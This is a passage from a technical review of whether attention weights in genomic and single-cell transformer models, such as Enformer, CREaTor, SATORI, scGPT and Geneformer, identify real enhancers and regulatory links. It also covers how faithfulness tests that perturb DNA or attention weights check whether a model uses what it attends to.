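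The comparison between cell types is more informative about attention. Avsec and colleagues calculated the gradients once for K562's CAGE tracks and once for the CAGE tracks of all cell types together. The K562 version did better, although the model and the method were the same. Enformer's attention map is the same for every cell type, so unlike a gradient for K562, it can't give an enhancer a low score just because K562 doesn't use it.

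Enformer can compete with ABC using only DNA as input, whereas ABC needs measured H3K27ac and Hi-C. Avsec and colleagues consider this remarkable. It is a good result, but the difference in information is smaller than it sounds, because Enformer was trained to predict K562's H3K27ac and CAGE tracks across most of the genome. The test included all the screened pairs, not only those in DNA held out from training, so at many of these loci the model had already learned from the activity data that ABC uses. Separate results for the held-out DNA would show how much this helped.

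### CREaTor

CREaTor's attention, unlike Enformer's, can adapt to K562, although the model was never trained on that cell line. Its developers combined the Fulco, Gasperini and Schraivogel screens and kept 1,859 candidate enhancers for 328 genes. *CREaTor* reports an auPRC of 0.620 and an AUROC of 0.834 for attention from the gene to the element. Dividing the attention by the logarithm of the distance between them raised these scores to 0.667 and 0.843.

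This adjustment is mild. The base-10 logarithm of the distance is 4 at 10 kb and 6 at 1 million base pairs, so dividing by it lowers the distant element's score by a third relative to the near one's. Dividing by the distance itself would lower it a hundredfold. The improvement from such a small correction suggests that CREaTor's attention doesn't already contain all the useful information about distance, which makes it less likely that distance explains its performance.

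Attention did better than distance alone and better than H3K27ac divided by distance, both overall and within groups of similar distance. The second baseline is H3K27ac divided by distance in the paper's figure, but in the methods section it combines H3K27ac with DNase. A baseline that includes DNase should be harder to beat, because Gschwind and colleagues found DNase-seq to be the best of 523 assays for estimating an enhancer's activity.

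The choice of pairs probably raised the auPRC. For the Gasperini and Schraivogel screens, the developers kept only genes with at least one positive enhancer and took their negatives from the other candidates within 1 million base pairs. This excluded genes with no detected enhancer, which are a difficult case because attention always ranks some element highest. CREaTor's 0.620 can't be compared with the 0.61 for ABC on the combined set, because that set has different pairs and a different share of positives.

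CREaTor also did better than Enformer, but the comparison didn't use Enformer's best score. CREaTor's developers averaged Enformer's gradients over all human tracks to imitate a cell type that Enformer wasn't trained on. This is a fair way to test predictions in new cell types, which is CREaTor's main purpose, but it doesn't show that CREaTor's attention finds enhancers in K562 better than Enformer's K562-specific gradients do.

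For the Fulco pairs, the developers also compared attention with the size of the change in expression. The rank correlation was −0.269, so silencing elements with more attention tended to reduce expression more. The correlation is weak, as one would expect if attention is better at separating enhancers from other elements than at measuring their strength.

The most striking single case is *MYC*, where CREaTor's attention has two groups of sharp peaks about 2 million base pairs downstream of the gene, at two known clusters of strong enhancers. ENCODE-rE2G and other models in Gschwind and colleagues' comparison missed three well-studied *MYC* enhancers at nearly that distance. One gene can't establish that CREaTor is generally good at such distances, but the model would be worth testing on the other very distant enhancer-gene pairs that screens have found.

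### EpiGePT

EpiGePT takes 128 kb of DNA and the expression levels of 711 transcription factors, which indicate the cell type. It predicts eight assay signals, including DNase, CTCF and H3K27ac. Because the expression levels enter the model before the attention layers, the attention map for the same DNA can differ between cell types.

*EpiGePT* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model reached an auPRC of 0.504 for pairs 30 to 45 kb apart in the Fulco data, compared with 0.307 for Enformer. In the Gasperini data, the model's auPRC ranges from 0.647 to 0.887 across distance groups, which is very high for a dataset with one positive per ten negatives. The paper describes dividing 664 candidate pairs into positives and negatives, which is puzzling because, according to *CREaTor*, the Gasperini screen identified 664 positive pairs. Unless the source and number of the negatives are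 clear, we can't know how far above chance 0.887 is.

The score is also poorly suited to testing whether an element regulates a particular gene. Gao and colleagues averaged the attention maps over layers and heads, then added up the attention that the element receives from all other positions in the window, not just from the gene's start. Two genes 10 kb apart have windows that share about 92% of their DNA, so the same element will usually get a similar total for both. Gao and colleagues also tried the weight from the element to the gene's start and found only slight differences. This weight is for the right pair of positions, but in the opposite direction from the one Avsec and colleagues used.

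The main text compares EpiGePT's attention with Enformer's scores, but gives no results for distance alone, H3K27ac divided by distance, or ABC. Using narrow distance groups reduces the need for the distance-only comparison, but not for the other two. Because EpiGePT has learned to predict H3K27ac, its attention should have to perform better than the H3K27ac signal itself.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on silencers, elements that lower a gene's transcription. They took 831 silencers from a database of high-throughput experiments in K562 and assigned each to the nearest gene, because no experiment had established which genes the silencers act on. For the negatives, they paired stretches of open DNA with their nearest genes. The target genes in both groups are therefore guesses made the same way, and the only known difference between the groups is whether the element is a silencer.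 The test can't show that attention links silencers to genes. For pairs 32 to 64 kb apart, EpiGePT's AUROC was 0.575 and Enformer's was 0.483, neither far from the chance level of 0.5.

In a more useful experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the attention on contact data by adding a penalty when its weights disagreed with HiChIP contacts. They left contacts from K562 and the B-cell line GM12878 out of the training. In the Gasperini data, the auPRC for pairs 24 to 40 kb apart rose from 0.652 to 0.695. Contact assays are no longer an independent test of the attention in this version, EpiGePT-3D, but CRISPRi is still a fair one. The improvement suggests that contacts in other cell types contain some information about which enhancers affect gene expression in K562.

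### Distant enhancers and newer models

By 2023 it was clear that models like Enformer make too little use of distant enhancers. Enformer captures the effects of promoters fairly well, but it underestimates the effects of many enhancers at medium and long distances, particularly those of highly expressed genes. Most of its predictive power for expression comes from sequence close to the gene's transcription start site, and the outer two-thirds of its input window adds very little.

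In the Enformer paper, performance dropped substantially when Avsec and colleagues restricted the model's attention to a 44 kb window, so Enformer does gain something from DNA further away. But both Enformer and Basenji2 were poor at predicting whether a genetic variant more than 1,000 base pairs from a gene's start raises or lowers its expression.

The likely cause is the same imbalance that complicates the benchmarks. Real enhancers become rarer with distance from a gene, while candidate elements are spread fairly evenly. Distant DNA in the training data is therefore mostly irrelevant to the gene, and a model can reduce its errors by largely ignoring it. This is a particular problem for attention because a distant enhancer can have a high weight even when removing it barely changes the prediction. Attention could then have a good auPRC even though the model makes almost no use of the enhancers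 with high weights.

Newer models take longer DNA sequences as input, about 500 kb for Borzoi and 1 million base pairs for AlphaGenome. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the CRISPRi pairs from the ENCODE-rE2G project. AlphaGenome did better than Borzoi, especially for enhancers more than 10 kb from the gene. Without any training on CRISPRi data, it came within 1% of the auPRC of the extended ENCODE-rE2G model, though its training data included DNase-seq, H3K27ac and contact maps, which are all the inputs to the ABC score. Both models still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers.

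AlphaGenome contains transformer layers, so its developers could have used attention for this test, but they used input gradients and also added the gradient score as a feature to ENCODE-rE2G. Attention is still used mainly in models like CREaTor, which take a list of candidate elements and link them to a gene. Each position in these models corresponds to one element, so the weights are easier to interpret than those between 128 bp bins. For models that take continuous DNA, a gradient is practical because it can be calculated for one gene in one cell type. It also depends on everything between the enhancer and the prediction, including the values that an attention map leaves out. A study that uses attention for such a model should also report the gradient and mutagenesis scores for the same pairs.

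## Checking attention between transcription factors and between genes

SATORI's attention scores link two motifs, and Geneformer's and scGPT's link two genes, so researchers usually check them against a list of known pairs. They rank all possible pairs by attention and count how many of the top pairs are on the list. This count is hard to interpret because every list is incomplete and some factors and genes get high scores whatever they are paired with.

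### Where the lists come from

The longest lists come from ChIP-seq. ChIP-Atlas, a public database, links a transcription factor to a gene if the factor has a peak within a set distance of the gene's start. *CREB-Regulated Transcriptional Coactivator 2 Proteome Landscape is Modulated by SREBF1* used a distance of 10 kb and removed targets with weak peaks. This still left 2,177 mouse genes for SREBF1 and 11,854 for CREB1, more than half of the mouse's protein-coding genes. Cusanovich and colleagues used the same 10 kb rule and saw few of the targets respond, so a factor probably doesn't regulate most of the genes on such a list in any given cell.

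TRRUST is a much shorter list of pairs, collected from the literature, in which a transcription factor regulates a gene. Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen used it in a large study of Geneformer and scGPT, released as a preprint in February 2026 (*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*) and revised that July (*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*). Kendiukhov counts 8,427 pairs in TRRUST, of which 58% are marked as activation or repression. He warns in the preprint that some of the other entries may have come from co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells. Those entries would favour any score that follows co-expression.

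HIPPIE lists pairs of human proteins that interact physically, so it is better for checking claims that two factors work together than claims that one regulates the other.

| List | What a pair means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChIP-seq targets | The factor binds near the gene | Long lists, in which many genes don't respond to the factor |
| TRRUST | Published evidence that the factor regulates the gene | Very few pairs, many of them for well-studied factors |
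| HIPPIE | The two proteins interact physically | Omits factors that cooperate without touching |

A pair missing from TRRUST may be false or untested. In one of Kendiukhov's analyses of scGPT, 1,930 genes formed about 3.7 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST contained 51 of them. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring targets of every gene selects 193,000 pairs. Even if these included all 51, TRRUST would support less than 0.03% of the selection. With so few listed pairs, the choice of measure can also reverse a result. As the number of cells rose from 200 to 3,000, the top-100 lists matched TRRUST less well, but AUROC over all pairs improved from 0.86 to 0.93.

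Sometimes no method does well. In brain tissue, attention had an AUROC of 0.524 against TRRUST, simple correlation had 0.521, and two programs for inferring regulatory networks had 0.523 and 0.526. A poor result on such a test is weak evidence against attention, because the reference list may not suit the tissue.

### SATORI's pairs of motifs

Ullah and Ben-Hur first tested SATORI on simulated DNA, where they knew which motifs interacted. They generated 120,000 random sequences, placing motifs for both SIX5 and ELF1 in 40,000 of them and for only one of the two in the other 80,000. They also scattered motifs for AP3 and TAL1 across the whole dataset as decoys. SATORI learned to separate the two groups perfectly, and all the significant interactions it found involved SIX5 and ELF1.

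Any useful method would pass this test, but passing it is easy. The negative sequences, which were never given both motifs, also served as the background for the significance test. Counting which motifs occur together would therefore have found the pair without attention weights. A harder simulation would put both motifs in every sequence and make the label depend on their spacing.

The second test used real DNA from K562. The positives were 25,134 open regions with ChIP-seq peaks for TAL1, GATA1 or GATA2, and the negatives were 80,000 other open regions. As expected, SATORI found several significant pairs of filters that matched TAL1 and GATA motifs. But when Ullah and Ben-Hur let the filters match any known human factor, the pairing of GATA with bHLH, TAL1's family, was only the thirteenth most frequent family pair, with 18 of roughly 1,180 interactions. They attribute this to family size,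 since large families offer more motifs for a filter to match. That is plausible, but it also means that a pair's frequency in SATORI's results is a poor guide to its importance.

The third test covered human promoters and produced 123 pairs of factors. Four are in TRRUST and nine are in HIPPIE. The chance figures and the last *P* values below are recalculated assuming that the 123 pairs are a random draw from the 11,175 possible pairs of 150 factors.

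| | TRRUST | HIPPIE |
|---|---|---|
| Listed pairs among 150 factors | 16 | 56 |
| Of these, found by SATORI | 4 | 9 |
| Expected by chance | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Share of SATORI's 123 pairs on the list | 3% | 7% |
| Published *P* value | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻²² |
| Recalculated *P* value | About 2 × 10⁻⁵ | About 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The *P* values can be this small even though few pairs are supported, because a *P* value only measures how surprising the overlap would be if SATORI had picked pairs at random. A random pick from the 11,175 pairs would almost never be one of the 16 in TRRUST, so even two matches would give a *P* value of about 0.01. The share of supported pairs, however, is limited by the length of TRRUST's list. A perfect method that returned 123 true pairs could have at most 16 of them in TRRUST, or 13%.

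We can't tell from either number how many of the 123 pairs are real. Four matches would suggest about 16 true pairs among the 123 if TRRUST contained a random quarter of all true pairs, and about 80 if it contained a random twentieth. Nobody knows which fraction is closer, so the 110 or more pairs without support could be mostly discoveries or mostly errors.

The published *P* value for HIPPIE also looks wrong. It would fit a pool of about 330,000 possible pairs, but 150 factors can form only about a thirtieth of that number. The TRRUST value would fit a pool of about 4,800. The HIPPIE value of 10⁻²² greatly overstates the evidence, but the conclusion still holds because the overlap exceeds chance with any reasonable pool.

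Random pairs are a weak background for this comparison. A well-studied factor has many entries in both databases and probably a well-characterised motif, which makes it easier for a filter to match. Such factors would produce some overlap even if SATORI paired them arbitrarily. Shuffling the partners while keeping the number of pairs per factor would control for this. The TRRUST matches are also a problem because TRRUST records that one factor regulates the other's gene, while SATORI's pairs are supposed to act together on the same stretch of DNA.

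Ullah and Ben-Hur also compared attention with FIS, a gradient-based score from an earlier method, DFIM. FIS measures how much mutating one motif in a sequence changes another motif's importance to the model's prediction. SATORI also detected 12 of the top 15 FIS interactions in the K562 data, 14 of 15 in human promoters and all 15 in *Arabidopsis*. These results partly address the concern that attention and gradients disagree, at least for this model. They are weaker evidence about biology, because both scores come from the same trained network and would share its mistakes. The FIS list is also sorted by how often a pair occurs, so common motifs could account for some of the agreement.

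### scGPT and ChIP-seq targets

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced *scGPT*, a model whose attention many researchers have since used to infer gene networks. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* illustrates the procedure with a version of scGPT fine-tuned on data from a CRISPR experiment. It averages the attention weights separately over control cells and cells in which the transcription factor BHLHE40 is repressed, and picks the 20 genes that the repression influences most. It then checks external databases to see which of these genes are known targets of BHLHE40.

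The number of matches means little without the length of the target list. Depending on the transcription factor, about a quarter to three quarters of randomly chosen genes can appear among its ChIP-seq targets. If a list contains 60% of the candidate genes, 20 random genes will include 12 targets on average, and 16 or more about 5% of the time. If the list contains only 10% of the genes, six or more matches will occur by chance about 1% of the time, so six matches would be stronger evidence than 16 from the longer list. Studies should therefore report how many matches random genes produce, preferably using genes with similar expression, since ChIP-seq tends to find peaks near active genes.

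A model fine-tuned on the repression experiment may highlight genes that respond to the factor indirectly. Many of these genes will be on a long ChIP-seq list anyway, so comparing the highlighted genes with that list can't separate direct targets from indirect ones.

### Geneformer and knockdown experiments

Kendiukhov used a more demanding test, based on a CRISPRi screen of more than 640,000 K562 cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov scored about 2,000 other genes by Geneformer's attention between each one and the silenced gene, then measured how well this score identified the genes whose expression changed. The simplest alternative score was the correlation between the two genes' expression in unperturbed cells.

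Across 280 silenced genes, attention in layer 13 had an average AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for correlation (*p* = 0.73). Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance using brain data, so this is a fair comparison. Layer 15 did somewhat better at 0.743, and its advantage over correlation persisted in cross-validation. However, attention beat correlation for only 161 of the 280 genes.

Both scores did much worse than the variance of the responding gene, which reached 0.881. Variance doesn't depend on which gene was silenced, so it ranks the responders in the same order every time. It predicts well because some genes readily show a detectable change whichever gene the experimenters silence.

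Kendiukhov then combined variance with mean expression and the dropout rate (the fraction of cells in which a gene goes undetected) and checked whether adding attention improved the prediction. It didn't in either K562 or RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of attention, layer 15 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| AUROC of correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| AUROC of variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
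| AUROC of the three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change after adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 result comes from 559,720 pairs of genes, so lack of data doesn't explain it. It also held for a more flexible model and for genes left out of training. Someone who wants to predict which genes will respond to a knockdown therefore seems to gain nothing from these attention scores.

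Attention may still contain information about regulation, because the genes that respond to a knockdown often differ from the direct targets. The July version states this distinction much more clearly and adds a control with simulated data. Adding a pairwise score in that control raised AUROC by about 0.5, which shows that the method can detect a strong planted signal. But Kendiukhov had rescaled the simulated genes so that variance was uninformative, which made the signal far easier to find than it would be in real cells.

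A more direct test of pairwise information would fix the responding gene and rank the silenced genes instead. The responding gene's variance would then be the same in every comparison, and only a score that depends on the pair could do better than chance.

### Removing heads

Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 heads to test whether those that best match TRRUST matter more than the others. The February version reports the resulting knockdown AUROC.

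| Heads removed | AUROC | Significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| 5 or 10 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 | No |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 | No |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 | No |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. Kendiukhov's summary from the same month, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, goes further and calls them the most dispensable "for the model's actual computation".

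The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. Removing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, and removing 50 didn't lower it at all, so the effect probably depends on which heads were drawn. The AUROC is also an odd outcome to use here, because it measures how well attention scores rank the responding genes and doesn't involve Geneformer's own output.

A more basic problem may be that some of the removed heads could not have affected the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov read the attention from that layer throughout, removing anything in a later layer could not have changed the result, because information flows only forwards. That would explain why switching off all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the AUROC by exactly zero. The layers that best match TRRUST are mostly late, so many of the "regulatory" heads may have had this problem, while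 about 14 of 20 random heads would lie before layer 13.

However, when Kendiukhov checked that the interventions disturbed the model, those on TRRUST-matching heads changed its output 23 times as much as those on the same number of random heads. This may be partly because late layers are closer to the output, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model doesn't need these heads.

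The July version adds a similar experiment on scGPT that measures recovery of TRRUST pairs. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 across repeated draws. The best-matching heads were therefore not consistently more important than random ones, but the random draws varied too much to rule out a moderate difference.

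### Results that favour attention

In RPE1 cells, attention clearly did better than correlation, and the advantage grew when Kendiukhov restricted the test to the 2,000 most variable genes, as in K562. But variance did better than attention, which added almost nothing to the gene-level features. In RPE1, attention was apparently just a better proxy for those features than correlation was. When the experimenters activated genes in K562 instead of silencing them, correlation did better, scoring 0.65 to attention's 0.55. Comparing attention with correlation in a single cell type can therefore mislead in either direction.

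The differences between layers also make biological sense. Attention in Geneformer's first layer agreed best with known protein interactions (AUROC 0.64), while agreement with the regulatory links in TRRUST was highest in layer 15 (AUROC 0.75, compared with 0.65 for correlation).

How much of this reflects regulation depends on the controls. After Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes, 97% of the association with TRRUST remained. This fits poorly with the claim in the preprint's title that attention captures co-expression, and the July version has a different title. But when Kendiukhov removed the part of the layer 13 scores that expression statistics could predict, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the signal above chance. Attention therefore seems to depend more on the kinds of genes involved than on their co-expression.

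Factors with many targets can also inflate scores. In an analysis of immune cells, GATA1 alone accounted for 18 of the 61 TRRUST pairs, so any score that rated GATA1 highly with every gene would have done well. Thirteen of the 18 factors in the analysis had only one or two testable targets. To control for this in K562, Kendiukhov shuffled the TRRUST pairs but kept the number of targets per factor. Attention still had an AUROC of 0.63 against the shuffled lists, so only a small part of the 0.66 depended on the actual pairs.

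The July version therefore includes a better test, ranking the genes separately for each of nine factors with at least four targets. The average AUROC was 0.65 in layer 13 and 0.67 in layer 17, and all nine factors scored above 0.5 in both layers. This is the best evidence in the study that Geneformer's attention contains some information about regulation. However, the comparison genes were all the non-targets, which may have lower or less variable expression than the targets.

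### Backgrounds matched on expression

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model*, used comparison genes with similar expression. Their model, scKITE, encodes a cell's gene expression as gene vectors. During training, two decoders attend to these vectors. One generates a description of the cell, and the other generates lists of transcription factors and their targets, which the program pySCENIC had inferred from expression and motifs.

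Zhang and colleagues tested the second decoder by giving it the name of a transcription factor and ranking all genes in the cell by the attention they received. They took the factor's known targets from CollecTRI, a public collection. They then sorted all genes into 25 bins, using five levels of average expression and five levels of detection frequency, and compared each target with random non-targets from the same bin, repeating the draw 20 times.

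Matching a factor's targets to non-targets with similar expression can change a result considerably. Suppose the targets have a median attention rank at the 70th percentile. That is 20 points above the median for all genes, which is 50. If the matched non-targets have a median of 66, the difference is only 4 points.

Targets ranked above their matched background for 32 of the 45 factors with enough data (*P* = 0.059). A test based only on these counts would have given about 0.007. The published test also uses the size of each difference, so its weaker result implies that the differences tended to be larger for the 13 exceptions. Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe the result as a tendency.

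Even this tendency may come partly from training. The researchers excluded a factor's training targets from the background but not from the CollecTRI targets they tested, so the decoder had already learned to output some of the tested pairs. For the factor TBX21, the highly ranked genes included targets that were not in the training lists. This is encouraging, but the test over all 45 factors should be repeated with only such targets.

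The result for the other decoder looks far stronger. While writing the name of a cell type, it gave that type's marker genes more attention than matched genes in 196 of 198 cell types (*P* = 3.7 × 10⁻³⁴). But marker genes are by definition more active in their own cell type than elsewhere, and the matching appears to use average expression over the whole training set. A marker for natural killer cells may have the same average as its matched gene and still be far more active in the natural killer cells where the researchers measured attention. Matching on expression within each cell type would show whether the decoder does more than attend to the most active genes.

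## Whether the model uses what it attends to

No assay involves the model, so agreement with ChIP-seq, Hi-C, CRISPRi or a list of known gene pairs can't show whether the model's predictions depend on the positions an attention map highlights. Matching biology and being faithful to the model are separate properties, and a map can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The prediction depends on the highlighted positions | The prediction hardly depends on them |
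|---|---|---|
| The map matches the assay | A model of CTCF binding attends to the CTCF motif, and scrambling the motif removes the prediction | A model attends to a real enhancer 80 kb from a gene but predicts the gene's expression from its promoter |
| The map doesn't match the assay | A promoter classifier attends to GC-rich DNA without binding sites, because its negative examples contained less G and C | The weights are almost uniform, so the top 10% of bins are arbitrary |

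Enformer may often be in the top-right situation, given how little it uses distant enhancers. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, replaced the outer parts of Enformer's input with N, the letter for an unknown base, and measured how well it still predicted expression in human tissues. With only the 1,001 base pairs around the gene's start, about 0.5% of the input, it explained about two-thirds as much variance as with the full input. The outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1%. For genetic variants linked to expression, the predicted effects faded quickly with distance from the gene, but the measured effects showed no systematic decline.

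The CTCF results for the Central Dogma Transformer may be another case of this. Three of the four CTCF sites at *CD55* have high attention, and Ota concludes that the model has learned to "attend to positions of known insulator function". Even if it has, its predictions may not depend on those sites. To test this, one could scramble the three sites, recompute the Enformer embeddings and check whether the predicted responses change more than they do after scrambling equally open DNA nearby.

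The bottom-left situation is easy to mistake for a failure of the explanation. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) found that the likelihood a small version of Evo 2 assigns to a sequence correlates at 0.96 with the sequence's share of A and T. The model also scored a bacterial promoter element slightly higher in the wrong place than in the right one. A faithful map of such a model would highlight AT-rich DNA wherever it occurred, so it would match binding sites poorly.

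### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied text models in which a recurrent network passes information along the sentence before a single attention layer weighs the words. It compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in the prediction when each word was left out. For film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the changes from leaving words out. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the correlations were low largely because the recurrent network mixed information between words before the attention layer, and most DNA models also mix information before attention.

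They then changed the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was a model that recognised diabetes in hospital notes. A few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

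Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights because no trained model had produced them. They instead trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different positions. This worked, but the second model's weights differed less from the first model's than the weights found in the earlier search.

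They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that learned them, by giving the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, weights from the full model | Simple model, weights from the second model |
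|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, while the second model's weights did much worse on three. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But another model can make the same predictions with different attention, so the original weights aren't the only way to explain those predictions.

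In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the model's decision. Removing inputs in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in order of gradient often changed it sooner still.

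Later work mostly treats raw attention as a weak guide to what a model uses. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives it as an example of a method that seemed interpretable by design but was notably criticized as unfaithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempted fixes, such as accounting for the size of the value vectors, and cites researchers who ask why anyone needs attention for explanation when saliency methods exist. The question is fair for DNA models too, since gradients and *in silico* mutagenesis are available for most of them.

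*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful explanation should identify the direction of an effect. Attention weights are never negative, so a site that raises predicted expression and one that lowers it can have the same weight.

### Changing the DNA

The most direct test of faithfulness changes the input:

1. Rank the positions by attention.
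2. Replace the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, and record the prediction each time.
3. Repeat this with random positions.
4. Start again from a fully masked sequence and restore the top positions first.

If attention is faithful, the prediction should fall faster in step 2 than in step 3, and recover quickly in step 4. Step 4 helps when sites are redundant. Suppose a model predicts high expression if either of two GATA1 sites is present. Deleting one site doesn't change the prediction, but restoring either one to a masked sequence makes the prediction high again.

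In *Transforming Genomic Interpretability*, Consens, Papernot and colleagues (2023) ran the deletion part on raw attention in DNABERT, the predecessor of DNABERT-2. They trained the model to recognise promoters and enhancers, mutated the 20 highest-ranked of 200 bases, and compared attention with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network. Each row gives the model's accuracy on 500 sequences.

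| Class | Original DNA | Top 20 by attention mutated | Top 20 by LRP mutated | All bases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (labelled "TATA" in the paper) | 0.968 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.306 |
| Enhancers | 0.876 | 0.512 | 0.490 | 0.386 |

For promoters, mutating the high-attention bases did no more damage than mutating random ones. For enhancers, attention did almost as well as LRP, and 20 mutations produced about three-quarters of the drop seen with fully random DNA. The LRP column shows the better of two LRP variants, which gives LRP a small advantage.

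The random baseline may have been too hard to beat. DNABERT reads overlapping tokens of six bases, so one mutation changes up to six tokens. Twenty neighbouring mutations change 25 tokens, but 20 scattered at random change about 92 of the 195 tokens in a 200-base sequence. If attention highlights a few continuous stretches, mutating them will do less damage than mutating random positions for this reason alone. Sliding the highlighted pattern along the sequence would give a fairer baseline, because it keeps the number and clustering of mutations the same.

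The result also depends on what replaces the original bases. N may be rare in the training data, random bases can create a new motif, and any replacement can change the GC content. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to predict the effect of an intervention that the model was trained to handle. With other interventions, a large change in the output may only show that the input was unlike the training data.

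To test a model of DNA methylation, *MEDNA-DFM* (2026) changes the motif GAGG to CTCC and runs of AAAA to TATA, which preserves GC content. Mutating both reduced performance the most. The paper leaves negative sequences unchanged as a control, but unchanged sequences always get the same predictions, so they can't show whether mutation itself reduces performance. Mutating the same number of bases elsewhere in the positive sequences would test this.

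For longer elements, *The Dark Regulome* (2026) replaces a whole annotated element with N and scores it by the change in the average log-likelihood of the bases within 10 kb of a gene's start. A negative score means the model predicts this DNA less well without the element. One could check whether high-attention elements score lower than similar elements with little attention. Scores for elements inside the 10 kb need careful interpretation, because the average includes their own bases.

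Small technical differences, such as whether an element falls on the border between two bins, can also change Enformer's predictions. Karollus and colleagues therefore averaged six runs for each sequence, covering both DNA strands and small offsets.

### Changing the attention weights

Changing the weights instead of the DNA tests the attention layer more specifically. Removing a weight and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith did, can change the update even when the removed position contributed nothing. In the toy example, the promoter gives an enhancer a weight of 0.64, but the enhancer's value is 0. Setting this weight to zero leaves the update at 0.70. Rescaling the remaining weights then raises the update to almost 2, because every other position's share almost triples. The test without rescaling measures what the enhancer contributes, and rescaling adds the effect of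 the enhancer's weight on the other positions' shares. Serrano and Smith rescaled to avoid giving the model unusually small vectors, but a study of DNA models could easily report both results.

Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones tests whether the model needs a learned attention pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their model with uniform weights, which let the other layers adapt. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first Central Dogma Transformer would suit this test because its raw weights for *FNDC5* were already nearly uniform. If a version with exactly uniform weights predicted as well, the peaks in the map could not be important to the model's accuracy.

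Switching off whole heads, as in the Geneformer experiment, is another version of this test, provided that the outcome is the model's own prediction.

Retraining from a different random start shows whether a map is stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight versions of their model and found that the attention weights hardly changed for single sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. It would be unwise to build an experiment around an enhancer that loses its high attention after retraining. A stable map can still be unfaithful, because every version may learn the same irrelevant pattern.

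Randomising a model's trained parameters should change its attention map. If the map stays the same, it reflects the architecture or the input rather than what the model learned. For example, DNABERT-2's fixed distance term would favour nearby positions even with random parameters. *AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) cites earlier work in which some saliency maps remained largely unchanged after randomisation.

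AttnGen, a model that distinguishes human from worm DNA, shows why one should check which score a test uses. Its accuracy fell from 96.9% to near chance as important bases were masked, but the bases were ranked by gradient, not by the model's attention weights. As defined in the paper, each base's attention weight comes from averaging the numbers in its embedding, so every A in a sequence gets the same weight. The attention weights therefore couldn't pick out a motif, regardless of how well the gradients did.

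### Five explanation methods compared

Zhou and colleagues, the Exeter group that used UniBind sites (not the developers of DNABERT-2), tested faithfulness and biological accuracy together. They trained DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 to predict the binding of five transcription factors, keeping chromosome 9 for testing. They applied five explanation methods, including *in silico* mutagenesis, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare a sequence with a reference and divide the difference in output among the bases. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of a sequence.

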